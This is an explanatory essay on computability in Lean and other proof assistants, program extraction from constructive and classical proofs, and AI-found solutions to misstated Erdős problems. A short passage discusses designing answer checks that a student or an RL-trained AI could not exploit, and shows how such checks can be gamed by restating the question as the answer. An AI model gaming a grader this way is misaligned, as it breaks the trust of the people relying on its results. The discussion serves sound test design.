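The `noncomputable` marker is more relevant to the question because it applies to data, not to proofs. Any definition that needs to run a marked one must also be marked. Theorems are never marked, so a non-constructive existence proof doesn't need the marker. It is needed only when someone uses `choose` to get an object out of that proof.

Sometimes the warning points to an easy improvement. The Lean Language Reference gives the example of a function that returns a value if it has one and otherwise returns an arbitrary element of the type. The first version assumes only that the type is non-empty, so it gets the element by choice and must be marked `noncomputable`. The second version serves the same purpose but requires the type to have a designated default element, so it compiles without the marker.

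But the marker also appears on good answers such as π. Mathlib's *Trigonometric functions* proves that cosine has a zero between 1 and 2, uses choice to pick one, and defines π as twice that zero. This differs from the definition of Siegel's constant because cosine has only one zero in that range, so the result doesn't depend on the choice, and we can prove bounds on it as tight as we like. When Lacker (2020), in *Pi*, asked whether the library contained the familiar 3.14, Johan Commelin searched the files and found proofs that π lies between 3.1415 and 3.1416.

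The nth prime is also marked noncomputable. The function in Mathlib's *The nth Number Satisfying a Predicate* works for any condition on natural numbers and returns 0 if fewer than n numbers satisfy it. No program can do this for every condition, because no program can always determine whether a search will eventually succeed. A search for the nth prime would always succeed because there are infinitely many primes, but Mathlib's general definition is still noncomputable.

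Some definitions marked `noncomputable` don't involve choice. The Lean Language Reference's *Modifiers* says that Lean doesn't generate code for certain features, such as recursors, the basic constructions behind definition by recursion. Even a simple function on lists may need the marker if it uses a recursor directly.

Conversely, a definition without the `noncomputable` marker may never produce an answer. In Tao's discussion, Jovan Gerbscheid gave a function that Lean compiles but that loops forever when run. We can even use a similar loop to define the function that solves the halting problem, and this definition compiles without the marker but never returns anything. Lean's `partial` keyword allows recursion without a proof that it ends, so we can write our own version of choice that calls itself. This gives us an element of `Decidable` for "this program halts". Every such element contains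 the correct answer, so we can prove in Lean that the resulting function is correct and that no program computes it.

### An answer as an expression

Tao had hoped to use the marker to tell whether a student had really computed an expression, but Kevin Buzzard pointed out that the answer might be π. Kenny Lau then suggested asking for a formula instead of a real number. The formula would be written in a small language with symbols for fractions, π, addition, multiplication, exponentials and logarithms, and a separate function would convert it to the real number it stands for. For example, the limit of (1 + π/n)^n is e^π, which a student would write as `exp pi`. Lean can display this formula even though it can't run the definition of the number.

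This works because a formula is data, and e^π and "the limit of (1 + π/n)^n" are different formulas for the same number. Tao thought the approach met his main requirement, a test that neither an unscrupulous student nor an AI trained by reinforcement learning could exploit. But Lau's first version and Tao's expanded copy of it both wrongly convert the product of two formulas to the *sum* of their values, so a student who wrote 2 × π would be credited with 2 + π. Lean accepts the definition because it is well-formed, and only a person who reads it will notice the mistake.

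Lau also showed that a language like this doesn't always stop a student from repeating the question as the answer. If the exercise is to calculate 2 + 2, the student can write code that has Lean do the addition and convert the result into the language. Tao suggested requiring that Lean display the answer within a few seconds, which would at least rule out answers that require a very long calculation.

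### Searching without a time limit

For natural numbers, Lean can get a witness without using choice to construct it. If a program can check whether a given n satisfies a property P, and `h` proves that some n does, then `Nat.find h` is the smallest such n. The code in LeanSearch's *Mathlib.Data.Nat.Find* starts at 0 and tests each number in turn. It uses the existence proof only to guarantee that the search ends, and it gives no bound on how many numbers it will test.

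A theorem of Lagrange implies that 991n² + 1 is a perfect square for some positive whole number n, and `Nat.find` turns this existence result into a definition that compiles. When run, it tests each n in turn. The smallest solution is 12,055,735,790,331,359,447,442,538,767, so the search would take about 380 billion years at a billion tests per second. A standard method using continued fractions finds the same number in a few dozen steps.

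Even if we prove the existence statement by supplying this 29-digit number as the witness, `Nat.find` will still search from 0, because Lean removes the proof, including the witness, before the program runs. To keep the number, we would have to define it as data.

Mathlib has similar functions for finite types, which go through every element. In Zivota's discussion, Jannis Limperg complained that this throws away a computation by wrapping the result in an existence statement and then recovers it in the slowest way possible. Miller agreed that people should use a better algorithm if they have one, but thought the general function was still worth having. If all you know is that exactly one element satisfies the condition, you can't do much better than try them all.

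### Isabelle, Rocq and Agda

Other proof assistants make different choices about how a proof of existence relates to data.

| Proof assistant | Can a program read the witness from an existence proof? | Excluded middle and choice |
|---|---|---|
| Lean | No | Choice is a standard axiom, and excluded middle follows from it |
| Isabelle/HOL | No, because proofs aren't objects in the logic | Both are built in |
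| Rocq (formerly Coq) | No, if the statement is in `Prop` | Optional axioms |
| Agda | Yes | Neither is built in, but users can assume them |

Isabelle/HOL has a choice operator that goes back to Hilbert. `SOME x. P x` is an object that satisfies P if anything does, and otherwise an arbitrary object of the right type. For example, "some prime that divides 10" is a single number, but we can't prove whether it is 2 or 5. *exists and choose* describes an equivalent operator in Verus, a tool for verifying programs written in Rust, and Lean can define one from `Classical.choice`. Isabelle has no equivalent of Lean's `noncomputable` marker, so users generally discover the problem when they try to generate executable code and Isabelle has no rule for calculating `SOME`. They can then prove that the object equals something computable, and Isabelle will use that equation to generate the code.

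Rocq separates propositions from data much as Lean does, and a program can't extract a witness from a proof of a statement in `Prop`. This lets Rocq erase proofs when it turns a development into a program. Rocq doesn't assume that any two proofs of the same statement in `Prop` are equal, but its documentation describes a separate universe, `SProp`, where they are. Excluded middle and choice come in optional library files, and a command like Lean's lists the axioms behind a result. Many Rocq developments use no axioms, so an empty list is common enough to be a useful sign that a proof is constructive.

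In Agda's standard library, a proof of "there is an n with P(n)" is a pair whose first component is the witness, so a proof with 2 and a proof with 5 are different objects. This makes a form of the axiom of choice provable. From a proof that for every x there is a y with R(x, y), we can define a function that takes x and returns the y given by the proof. Excluded middle doesn't follow, because the function only returns what the proof already contained. Users who want classical logic can postulate it, but a calculation that reaches the postulate gets stuck. Agda also has a safe mode that rejects postulates.

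### Classical logic as the default

The argument for Lean's approach is mainly practical. Most mathematicians use excluded middle without thinking about it, and a library that made them avoid it would lose many contributors. It would also need extra assumptions, or several versions of a theorem, wherever constructive mathematics distinguishes statements that classical mathematicians regard as equivalent. Buzzard's course file on choice turns compilation off at the top, with the comment "because everything is noncomputable". Theorem Proving in Lean 4 describes the classical position as a separation of concerns, in which people can write programs in one part of the system and use whatever logic they like to prove things about them. For example, a proof that the continued-fraction method for 991n² + 1 is correct can use excluded middle without slowing the method down.

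Classical logic doesn't stop people from giving explicit constructions. Miller points out that Mathlib usually defines an object directly where possible, instead of proving that one exists and leaving the reader to extract it.

The argument against is that information is easy to discard and hard to recover. Zivota ran into this in a small project on projective geometry. One axiom was that any two points lie on a common line, and he used `choose` to define the line through two points. This made the definition noncomputable, even in examples where anyone could calculate the line. He considered assuming a function that gives the line instead, but Miller noted that if the two points are the same, many lines pass through them, and the function has to return one. Miller also suggested keeping the axiom and providing the function separately for the examples that have one. Either solution is easy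 in a small project, but changing a basic definition in a large library can break thousands of proofs that depend on it.

The problem is more serious for constructivists, because by their standards many theorems in a library built on choice don't mean what their wording suggests.

Even a fully constructive proof may not provide a useful method. The odd order theorem implies that any finite group with an odd number of elements breaks down into particularly simple pieces. Reid Barton recalled in Zivota's discussion that when Georges Gonthier's team proved it in Coq, Gonthier would mention that the proof was constructive and so gave an algorithm for finding the pieces. Barton found this strange, because once we know the theorem is true, we can find the pieces by testing every subset of the group. A group of 105 elements has about 4 × 10^31 subsets. Nobody in the discussion knew what algorithm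 Gonthier's proof contained, but Buzzard was willing to bet that it was a lot worse than Barton's.

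## Extracting a witness from a formal proof

A constructive proof that something exists contains a program for finding it, and several proof assistants can extract that program automatically. In the early 2000s, researchers tried this with a Coq (now Rocq) proof that every non-constant polynomial has a complex root. The extracted program ran for a week on x² − 2 without producing an answer. Some classical proofs also yield programs, but this is guaranteed only for theorems of certain logical forms.

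### Proofs as programs

Realizability is a way of reading a constructive proof as a program. It specifies what data the proof of each kind of statement must provide:

- P and Q: data for P and data for Q.
- P or Q: a label showing which of them holds, and data for that one.
- If P then Q: a function that turns data for P into data for Q.
- For all x, P(x): a function that takes x and returns data for P(x).
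- There is an x with P(x): a particular x, and data for P(x).

Extraction drops the proofs of negative statements and of equations between whole numbers, because these statements need no data. If R(x,y) is such a statement, a proof of "for every x there is a y with R(x,y)" becomes a function that takes x and returns a suitable y.

For example, we can prove by induction that every natural number n equals 2m or 2m + 1 for some m. For n = 0, take m = 0. If n = 2m, then n + 1 = 2m + 1, so m stays the same. If n = 2m + 1, then n + 1 = 2(m + 1), so m goes up by one. The extracted program starts at 0 and follows these rules until it reaches n.

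*Verified Program Extraction in Number Theory* (2025) describes how Minlog, a proof assistant designed for extraction, does this. Minlog determines from the theorem what type of data the program must return, builds the program by following the structure of the proof, and then proves that the program is correct. The halving program is therefore correct, but it needs a million steps to halve a million. If we instead prove the statement by building n up from its binary digits, the program only has to drop the last digit.

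### A root-finding program in Coq

Radboud University's *The "Fundamental Theorem of Algebra" Project* describes how Henk Barendregt's group in Nijmegen formalized the theorem in Coq, finishing in November 2000. They chose a proof by Hellmuth and Martin Kneser because it is constructive and repeats a calculation that converges to a root. The code came to about 35,000 lines.

The group described the real numbers by a list of axioms so that anyone could later supply a specific construction. Geuvers, Pollack and colleagues point out in *A Constructive Algebraic Hierarchy in Coq* that the proof can't compute a root until someone supplies one. They also warn that the most straightforward construction, which represents a real number by a sequence of fractions, is too slow for practical computation.

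The first attempt at extraction ran out of computing resources before it produced any program. Coq's extraction normally discards proofs, but some proofs about real numbers contain data the program needs. To calculate log x, for instance, a program that has only approximations of x needs a positive lower bound for x, which it gets from the proof that x is positive. The Nijmegen group had therefore stored every proof as data, which made the program enormous.

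Cruz-Filipe and Spitters, in *Program extraction from large proof developments*, separated the statements that carry data, such as x < y, from those that don't, such as x = y and x ≤ y. More than 90% of the proof terms turned out to carry none. Extraction now worked, and the first program was 15 MB. They then made it smaller by changing the formal proof:

| Change to the formal proof | Size of the program afterwards |
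|---|---|
| None (first successful extraction) | 15 MB |
| Use ≤ instead of < in the definition of a convergent sequence | 8 MB |
| Use ≤ where possible in the main lemma | 6.5 MB |
| Define division more simply | 3.4 MB |
| Various small changes | 3 MB |

Replacing < with ≤ does not change which sequences converge, but it removes a lot of code from the extracted program. Suppose a proof shows that a < b through the chain a < x₁ < x₂ < x₃ < b. The extracted program keeps the data for all four steps. If the proof instead shows that a ≤ x₃ and x₃ < b, the program keeps only the data for the last step.

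Much of the remaining code came from a bug in Coq. The program spelled out the definition of the complex numbers in full about 130 times, at around 5,000 characters each, instead of referring to it by name. Pierre Letouzey's fix made all extracted programs about 80% smaller.

### What the program could compute

In *A Large-Scale Experiment in Executing Extracted Programs*, Cruz-Filipe and Letouzey (2005) compiled the program and ran it on x² − 2. It hadn't finished after a week, so they looked for the cause in two simpler calculations from the same library.

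The first was the number e, which is the sum of 1/n! over all n. The program produced the first five approximations instantly and the sixth in a few seconds, but the seventh didn't finish in over an hour. To divide by a factorial such as 6!, it counted to 720 one unit at a time and then built the real number 720 as 1 + 1 + ... + 1. It also had to show that 720 isn't zero, which meant calculating the factorial the same way again.

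Cruz-Filipe and Letouzey changed the definition so that the program multiplied instead of counting. They also used the specific construction of the real numbers to prove more directly that factorials are positive. The program could then produce the 140th approximation, which has 241 correct digits, in under five minutes. The same algorithm took 17 milliseconds in the commercial system Mathematica, on a computer about a third as fast.

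The second calculation was √2, which the root-finding program needed repeatedly.

| Version of the √2 program | Result |
|---|---|
| From the original proof | Second approximation after 52 hours |
| From a proof for increasing functions | Second approximation after 16 seconds, later 5 |
| With more direct proofs, compiled through Haskell | Tenth approximation after 8 seconds, but only three correct digits by the twelfth |
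| From a new proof written for extraction | More than 40 correct digits in under 3 minutes |

All four versions trap a zero of x² − 2 in smaller and smaller intervals. The usual method checks the sign of the function at the midpoint. But a program that has only approximations of a number may never be able to determine that the number is exactly zero. The original proof therefore looks for a point near the middle where the function is not zero, which requires rewriting the polynomial in a complicated form. After 52 hours, the second approximation was 0, the same as the first.

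An easier method works for an increasing function. We calculate its values one third and two thirds of the way along the interval. The second value is larger, so they can't both be zero. With enough precision, we can show either that the first is negative and discard the left third of the interval, or that the second is positive and discard the right third.

Even this version soon became too slow. Each step keeps two thirds of the interval, so gaining one decimal digit takes nearly six steps. Each step took about three times as long as the one before, so every extra digit would have made a step roughly 500 times slower. Part of the problem was that the library never simplified fractions. The tenth approximation had 46 digits in both the numerator and the denominator, although it equaled 27,755/19,683.

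For the last version in the table, Letouzey and Helmut Schwichtenberg wrote a separate, much smaller formal proof designed for extraction. It simplified fractions, included convergence rates for its sequences, and otherwise used the same method for increasing functions. The whole program had about 600 lines. They assumed some logical steps as axioms, so the proof of correctness was incomplete.

This experiment is strong evidence that a constructive proof guarantees a program but not a usable one. Proofs of the same fact about √2 gave programs with very different running times, so the theorem alone doesn't determine which program we get. Mathematicians like general lemmas and freely use the same hypothesis several times. In an extracted program, a general lemma can mean a slower algorithm, and each use of a hypothesis can repeat the whole calculation that establishes it.

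Careful design can avoid much of this. *Optimizing a Certified Proof Checker for a Large-Scale Computer-Generated Proof* (2015) acknowledges that formalizing a textbook proof won't normally produce an efficient program as a by-product, but shows that small changes to a formal proof can make the extracted program much faster. The program in that work also leaves some of the calculation to an untrusted program and only checks the results.

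For the real numbers, people have had more success choosing a fast algorithm first and then proving it correct. *Computer certified efficient exact reals in Coq* (2011) reports that this approach cut the time to calculate 300 decimals of π inside Coq from 55 seconds to 0.8. In *Extracting efficient exact real number computation from proofs in constructive type theory* (2022), the extracted program uses an existing Haskell library for basic arithmetic, so the user has to trust the library as well as the proof.

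### Extraction from a classical proof

Realizability doesn't apply directly to classical proofs, because the law of excluded middle gives "P or not P" without a label showing which holds. But if a theorem has the form "for every x there is a y with R(x,y)", and a computer can check R, two translations turn its classical proof into a constructive one.

The first is the negative translation of Kurt Gödel and Gerhard Gentzen, which *On the Limits of Recursive Characterizations in the Refined $A$-Translation* (2026) defines for arithmetic. It replaces "there is a y" with "not every y fails", and treats "or" similarly. If classical arithmetic proves a statement, constructive arithmetic proves its translation. But as *Computational Interpretations of Markov's principle* (2016) points out, it's not clear how to get a witness from a statement of this kind.

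Harvey Friedman's 1978 A-translation solves this problem. It essentially replaces "contradiction" throughout the proof with another statement A, and the proof still works. "Not P" becomes "if P then A". Friedman lets A be the statement we want to prove, that there is a y with R(x,y). The translated theorem is "if every y with R(x,y) gives A, then A". The condition is true because any y with R(x,y) is a witness for A. So we have a constructive proof of A, and we can extract y from it.

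For example, let f be an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. We want to show that two places have the same value. This is obvious from the first three terms, but we can also prove it in a roundabout way. Suppose there is no such pair.

1. For every N, there is a 1 at place N or later. Otherwise f(N) and f(N+1) are both 0, so N and N + 1 are a pair, which is a contradiction.
2. So there is a 1 at some place n, and another at some later place m. These are also a pair, which is a contradiction.

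It isn't obvious how to turn this into a program, because step 1 promises a 1 that may not exist. If f is always 0, no search will find one. But if we replace "contradiction" with "we have found a pair", the same steps give this program:

1. Look at f(0) and f(1). If both are 0, return 0 and 1. Otherwise let n be the first of these places that has a 1.
2. Look at f(n+1) and f(n+2). If both are 0, return n + 1 and n + 2. Otherwise let m be the first of these places that has a 1, and return n and m.

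For the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, ..., the extracted program reads four terms and returns places 1 and 3. A program based on the obvious proof would read three terms and return places 0 and 2. The extracted program is correct, but it reads an extra term because it follows the proof's roundabout argument.

*The computational content of classical arithmetic* (2009) gives the general result that if classical arithmetic proves that for every x there is a y with R(x,y), and a simple kind of program can check R, then there is a computable function F for which constructive arithmetic proves R(x,F(x)) for every x. *Existential witness extraction in classical realizability and via a negative translation* (2011) describes ways to read the classical proof itself as a program, without translating it first. *Typed realizability for first-order classical analysis* (2015) extends extraction from arithmetic to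 classical analysis.

### Theorems that don't guarantee a program

For every program there is a bit b that is 1 if the program halts and 0 if it never does. This follows in one line from excluded middle, but computing b would solve the halting problem, so we can't extract a program that computes b from any proof of the statement.

The A-translation fails here because we can't check the claim that a program never halts. The translated claim is only that if the program halts at some step, then A holds, where A is the statement that a correct bit exists. This is true of every program, because the correct bit is 1 for any program that halts. The translated claim therefore doesn't justify choosing 0, so we can't complete the final step of Friedman's argument.

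Asking for less than the bit doesn't necessarily help. *The unreasonable effectiveness of Nonstandard Analysis* (2015) discusses a similar theorem, that for every program there is a number y that records its halting run if the program halts. Computing even an upper bound on y for every program would solve the halting problem, as would computing a rate of convergence for Specker's sequence.

The logical form of a theorem therefore tells us what to expect from a classical proof:

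| Form of the theorem | Example | Is a program guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| There is an x with a checkable property | A Fermat number that isn't prime | Yes |
| For every x there is a y, and we can check y | A prime above any given number | Yes |
| There is a C that works for every q | The constant in Siegel's theorem for a given ε | The proof doesn't give C |
| For every x there is a y that works for every z | The bit that shows whether a program halts | No, and sometimes no program exists |

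For the first two forms, we don't need to look inside the proof, because a search like Lean's `Nat.find` will eventually succeed. Extraction is still useful because it may give a faster program or a bound on the search, as in the work that Kreisel started.

A search like this doesn't work for Siegel's constant, which has to hold for infinitely many values of q, and the theorem's form doesn't guarantee that the proof contains a suitable constant.

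If a polynomial has rational coefficients, we can check that its absolute value at a candidate root is less than, say, 1/100, though we can't always check that a complex number is exactly a root. If the leading coefficient is 1, the absolute value of the polynomial at z is the product of the distances from z to its roots, so a small enough value means that z is close to a root. A classical proof of the root theorem is therefore enough to guarantee that a search will find approximate roots.

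For x² − 2, this crude search would have done much better than the program that ran for a week. If we try the fractions between 0 and 2 with denominators 1, 2, 3 and so on, we reach 17/12 in fewer than 160 tests, and (17/12)² − 2 is about 0.007. But for 40 correct digits we would need denominators of around 10^20, which gives too many fractions to test, while the program designed for extraction took less than three minutes. Separate searches for each level of precision could also jump between √2 and −√2, whereas the constructive proof gives a sequence that converges to a single root.

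A formal language can also distinguish the two meanings of "there is". *Fundamentals of computability logic 2020* (2019) has one operator for the claim that a y exists and another that requires a method for finding y. With the second operator, the statement about halting is false. In Lean, a problem setter can get a similar effect by asking for a function as data, but must also exclude functions defined with classical choice.

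### Higman's lemma

Another test case is a theorem that Graham Higman proved in 1952. In any infinite list of words over a finite alphabet, some word embeds in a later one, meaning we can get the earlier word by deleting letters from the later one. For example, "cat" embeds in "chariot". A computer can easily check whether one word embeds in another, so the theorem has a suitable form for extraction.

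The best-known proof, by Crispin Nash-Williams, is non-constructive because it relies on choices that no program can make in general. Nash-Williams supposes that some list has no such pair, and calls any list like this bad. Among all bad lists, he picks one whose first word is as short as possible, then one whose second word is as short as possible given the first, and so on forever. He then derives a contradiction by constructing an even smaller bad list.

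In his 1990 doctoral thesis, Chetan Murthy applied the A-translation to this proof in the proof assistant Nuprl, but the resulting program was too large to be of practical use. Starting from a constructive proof by Thierry Coquand and Daniel Fridlender, Stefan Berghofer later used Isabelle to extract a short program that runs. As with √2, a different proof helped more than a better extraction tool. Monika Seisenberger and others have worked on both classical and constructive proofs in Minlog.

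We can find the pair without an extracted program by reading the words in order, comparing each new word with all the earlier ones, and stopping at the first match. No correct method can stop sooner, because it has to read both words of some pair. The extracted programs are interesting mainly because they show that even a proof like Nash-Williams's has computational content.

### Tools in 2025 and 2026

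Some recent tools use these ideas to make automated proofs constructive. *When Agda met Vampire* (2026) connects Agda with Vampire, an automated prover that works by contradiction. Such a proof shows only that the goal G can't be false, which isn't enough in Agda's constructive logic. A variant of Friedman's trick turns the result into a proof of G itself if every premise is a Horn clause, meaning a rule of the form "if P₁, P₂, ... all hold, then Q", rather than one that concludes "Q or R".

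A 2025 project connected Lean to Rocq's verified extraction system by translating Lean programs into a form that the Rocq tools can compile. But it erases proofs first, as Lean's own compiler does, so it can't recover a witness from an existence theorem. As of October 2026, no widely used tool seems to recover such witnesses for Mathlib.

A tool that extracts witnesses should be possible in simple cases, because a program outside Lean's logic could read the witness from the stored proof. If the proof relies on classical choice to get its witness, the tool would first have to translate the proof or find a constructive replacement. Most of Mathlib depends on that axiom, so it's usually easier to ask the person or model that wrote the proof to define the object explicitly.

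## Erdős problems: correct solutions to questions Erdős did not mean

In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran its mathematics agent Aletheia on 700 of Paul Erdős's problems that a public database listed as open. Mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of its solutions. Of these, 63 were correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős had in mind. The other 50 correct solutions solved a different problem, either because the written question was wrong or because Aletheia read it in a way Erdős didn't intend.

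Erdős, who died in 1996, left more than a thousand questions scattered through papers and problem collections, some with cash prizes. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website in 2023. "Open" on this site roughly means that at least one mathematician has searched for a published solution without finding one. Some of the problems have had little or no serious attention.

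### From 700 problems to 13 answers

Aletheia writes its proofs in ordinary mathematical language, and a language-model verifier then checks them for errors. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a week-long run and the grading of its results. A group of mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant fields, quickly narrowed the results to 27 promising candidates, which specialists then examined closely.

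| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems given to Aletheia | 700 |
| Solutions that its verifier passed as potentially correct | 212 |
| Solutions with a definite grade (the other 12 were ambiguous) | 200 |
| Wrong | 137 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 |

Of the 13, five seemed to be new, three repeated published solutions that Aletheia had apparently found independently, and five pointed to a solution in the literature. The specialists thought none of the five new results would make a research paper on its own.

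The most common cause of the 50 misses was a mix-up over conventions. Bloom's site explains which definitions it uses, but nobody had given Aletheia that explanation. For example, the "convolution" of a set of numbers with itself can count the ways to write n as a sum of two members or as a product of two members. If the set is all the positive whole numbers and n is 6, the first count is 5 (1 + 5, 2 + 4, 3 + 3, 4 + 2 and 5 + 1) and the second is 4 (1 × 6, 2 × 3, 3 × 2 and 6 × 1). Both definitions are standard, but using products instead of sums may make a hard question easy.

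In other cases the question itself was misstated, because either the website had copied it incorrectly or Erdős had left out a condition. These errors often made the problem trivial. Checking whether correct solutions were already published and whether they addressed the intended problem took longer than any other step of the project, and it reduced the count substantially, to 13.

None of this work used a proof assistant, so the 50 misses are not failures of formal proof. Feng and colleagues argue that formal verification wouldn't have helped, because an expert would still have to decide whether a verified proof addresses the intended question. They are right about errors in the source, since a faithful Lean translation of a flawed question has the same flaw. A proof checker would have rejected the 137 wrong solutions, but it could have accepted all 50 misses.

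The argument is weaker for conventions. Anyone who writes "convolution" in Lean has to choose one of the two definitions, and someone who has read Bloom's explanation would clear up the confusion before starting the proof. But this benefit comes from stating the question carefully, which would have worked just as well in English.

### A graph with too many vertices

Erdős-75, the 75th problem in the database, shows how hard a flawed statement can be to notice. The chromatic number of a graph is the smallest number of colors that lets us color every vertex so that no edge joins two vertices of the same color. An independent set is a set of vertices with no edges between them. The problem asks for an infinite graph with these properties:

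- Its chromatic number is ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable infinity.
- For every ε > 0, if n is large enough, any n of its vertices include an independent set of more than n^(1−ε).

The whole graph needs uncountably many colors, but every finite piece of it is nearly as easy to color as a graph with very few edges.

Aletheia answered yes by using a theorem that Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020. For any function f, there is a graph with chromatic number ℵ₁ in which every subgraph that needs k ≥ 3 colors has at least f(k − 3) vertices. Aletheia took f(x) = 2^(2^x). The rest is short:

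1. If a subgraph with n vertices needs k colors, then n is at least 2^(2^(k−3)), so k is at most log₂ log₂ n + 3.
2. The vertices of any one color form an independent set, and the largest of these sets has at least n/k members.
3. So there is an independent set of at least n/(log₂ log₂ n + 3) vertices, which exceeds n^(1−ε) once n is large enough.

A subgraph with 2^64 vertices, for example, needs at most 9 colors, so at least a ninth of its vertices form an independent set. The proof is correct and relies on a substantial theorem, so it gives no sign that the question was misstated. But outside experts told the team that Erdős had left out the condition that the graph have only ℵ₁ vertices. The theorem Aletheia used sets no such limit.

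This condition also matters in a stronger version of the problem on the website, which asks for independent sets that contain a fixed share of any n vertices. Another DeepMind model solved the version without the condition by using a shift graph. The vertices of this graph are the pairs (x, y) with x < y from an ordered set D, and each vertex (x, y) is joined to every vertex (y, z). To find a large independent set among any n vertices, assign each member of D to group A or B by coin toss, and keep the pairs (x, y) with x in A and y in B. No two of these are joined, because the shared element would have to be in both groups. Each pair has a 1 in 4 chance of being kept, so some split of D keeps at least n/4 of them.

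If D is large enough, the graph has chromatic number ℵ₁. (The model's argument for this contained an invalid step, which the team repaired by assuming the continuum hypothesis, that no infinity lies between the sizes of the whole numbers and the real numbers.) But a shift graph with only ℵ₁ vertices never needs ℵ₁ colors. There are at least ℵ₁ infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, so we can label each member of D with a different one. Then color (x, y) by the first place where the labels of x and y differ, together with the digit of x at that place, which uses only countably many colors. If (x, y) and (y, z) had the same color, the labels of x and y would have the same digit at a place where they differ, which is impossible. The missing condition therefore rules out the whole construction.

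The database had copied Erdős accurately. He omitted the condition in one 1995 paper but included it in another from the same year and in a 1982 paper with András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi.

### Factorials that divide each other too easily

Erdős-728 had a trivial witness from the start. It comes from Erdős, Graham and colleagues (1975), in *On the Prime Factors of (2n choose n)*. Suppose that a and b are both larger than εn, for some small fixed ε, and that a + b > n + c log n. Can

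n! (a + b − n)! / (a! b!)

be a whole number?

Taking a = b = n works, because a + b − n is then also n and the fraction is n! n!/(n! n!) = 1. For n = 10 and c = 1, the sum a + b is 20, well above the required 12.3. More generally, a = n works with any b, because a + b − n then equals b and the factorials cancel.

Either of two restrictions can exclude this witness. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, requires a and b to be at most (1 − ε)n. The Lean version in Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728* instead adds an upper limit, a + b < n + C′ log n, and calls the problem trivial without it. For large n, this limit rules out a = b = n. It also rules out a = n with a smaller b, because b would then be less than C′ log n, which is less than εn. The remaining conditions are harder to satisfy. A small example is n = 6, a = 5 and b = 3, where 5! × 3! = 720 divides 6! × 2!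 = 1,440.

The Lean version asks for only one triple (a, b, n) for each pair of constants C < C′, and for some pairs a small case is enough. With C = 1 and C′ = 2, the triple a = 3, b = 2, n = 3 meets every condition as long as ε is below 2/3, using the earlier trick of taking a = n. But the statement must hold for every C and C′ after ε is fixed. Since a + b − n is at least 1, log n must exceed 1/C′, so a small enough C′ makes n so large that, in the trick, b = a + b − n falls below εn. The quantifiers therefore make the statement non-trivial, which a reader could easily overlook.

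On 4 January 2026 Kevin Barreto announced a solution. He had used GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI language model, to find an argument and had used Aristotle, a system from Harmonic, to turn it into a Lean proof. The question on the website was vague, and people on its forum decided that he had solved one reading but not the one that mattered. The next day he asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether the argument extended to the version the forum had settled on. Its answer was yes, and on 6 January Aristotle produced a formal proof.

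The theorem is that for any 0 < C₁ < C₂ and 0 < ε < 1/2, there are infinitely many triples with a and b between εn and (1 − ε)n, a! b! dividing n! (a + b − n)!, and a + b − n between C₁ log n and C₂ log n. Sothanaphan explains the proof, which goes roughly like this:

1. Let n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, with k close to a constant times log m. Dividing out the common factors leaves the claim that the binomial coefficient C(m+k, k) divides C(2m, m). In the example above, m = 3 and k = 2, and 10 divides 20.
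2. Treat one prime p at a time. By a theorem of Ernst Kummer, the number of times p divides C(2m, m) is the number of carries when we add m to itself in base p. For m = 3 in binary, 11 + 11 = 110 has two carries, and 20 is divisible by 2 exactly twice.
3. Primes above 2k cause no trouble. If p^j divides one of the numbers from m + 1 to m + k, the last j digits of m in base p are all large enough to produce a carry.
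4. For smaller primes, we want an m with many large digits, and so many carries, but no unusually high power of p dividing any of the numbers from m + 1 to m + k. Most m have both properties. The exceptions for all these primes together don't fill the range from M to 2M, so some m in that range works for every prime at once.

Tao described the problem as solved "in the spirit of the problem", as the website's community had reconstructed it. He also noted that the argument allows a + b − n to be far larger than any multiple of log n. A literature search found no earlier solution. However, the method is close to one Carl Pomerance had used for similar questions, and he soon extended his work to cover this problem. The flawed wording may partly explain why nobody had solved the problem before.

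### Working out what Erdős meant

The best evidence of intent usually comes from the text around the question. Just before posing this one, the 1975 paper recalls an older result of Erdős that n!/(a! b!) can't be a whole number if a + b exceeds n by more than a constant times log n. The paper then multiplies the fraction by (a + b − n)! and asks whether the product can be a whole number when a + b is above that limit. This question makes sense only if a + b is close to the limit.

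The condition b > εn supports the same conclusion. If a + b may be as large as 2n, the condition does nothing useful, since a = b = n satisfies it. But if a + b has to stay close to n + c log n, the condition excludes exactly the trivial solution with a = n and b near c log n. So the authors had probably seen the trick and thought they had ruled it out.

The 1982 paper already contains essentially the same solution as the DeepMind model's to the stronger version of Erdős-75, with no limit on the number of vertices. Erdős co-wrote that paper, so he is unlikely to have been asking for this solution in 1995.

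The evidence is less clear for Erdős-124, which Aristotle solved in Lean in November 2025. The problem starts with a list of whole numbers d, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. One such list is 3, 4 and 7, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The problem is to determine whether every sufficiently large number is a sum of powers of the numbers in the list, with each power of each number used at most once.

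If 1 counts as a power of each d, the proof takes only a few lines. The powers of d below any number x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1), so all the powers below x add up to at least x − 1. So no power exceeds the sum of the smaller ones by more than 1. With 3, 4 and 7, the powers are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, .... Sums of the three 1s give every number up to 3, including the 3 extends this to 6, including the 4 extends it to 10, and continuing this way never leaves a gap. Without the 1s, the smaller powers can add up to too little, and the argument fails.

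Erdős asked the harder version, without the small powers, in a 1996 paper with Stefan Burr, Ronald Graham and Wen-Ching Winnie Li. He asked the easier version in two solo problem collections from 1997. In the Lean forum thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, Buzzard and Xue, 2025), Bloom suggested that Erdős might have meant the harder version in 1997 too and miswritten it. He called this speculation and mentioned as a point against it that the easy argument doesn't appear in the 1996 paper, which is weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it.

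Expected difficulty is a less reliable guide to whether a question is misstated, because many of Erdős's problems are easy. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem* quotes Tao's warning that their difficulty varies by "several orders of magnitude". Among the 13 solutions that did answer the intended question, Feng and colleagues found one that was a variant of a 2012 Chinese competition problem and another that followed from an offhand remark in a 1981 paper. An easy solution, especially to a question Erdős returned to for decades, is a reason to reread the question and its source, but it doesn't prove that the question is wrong.

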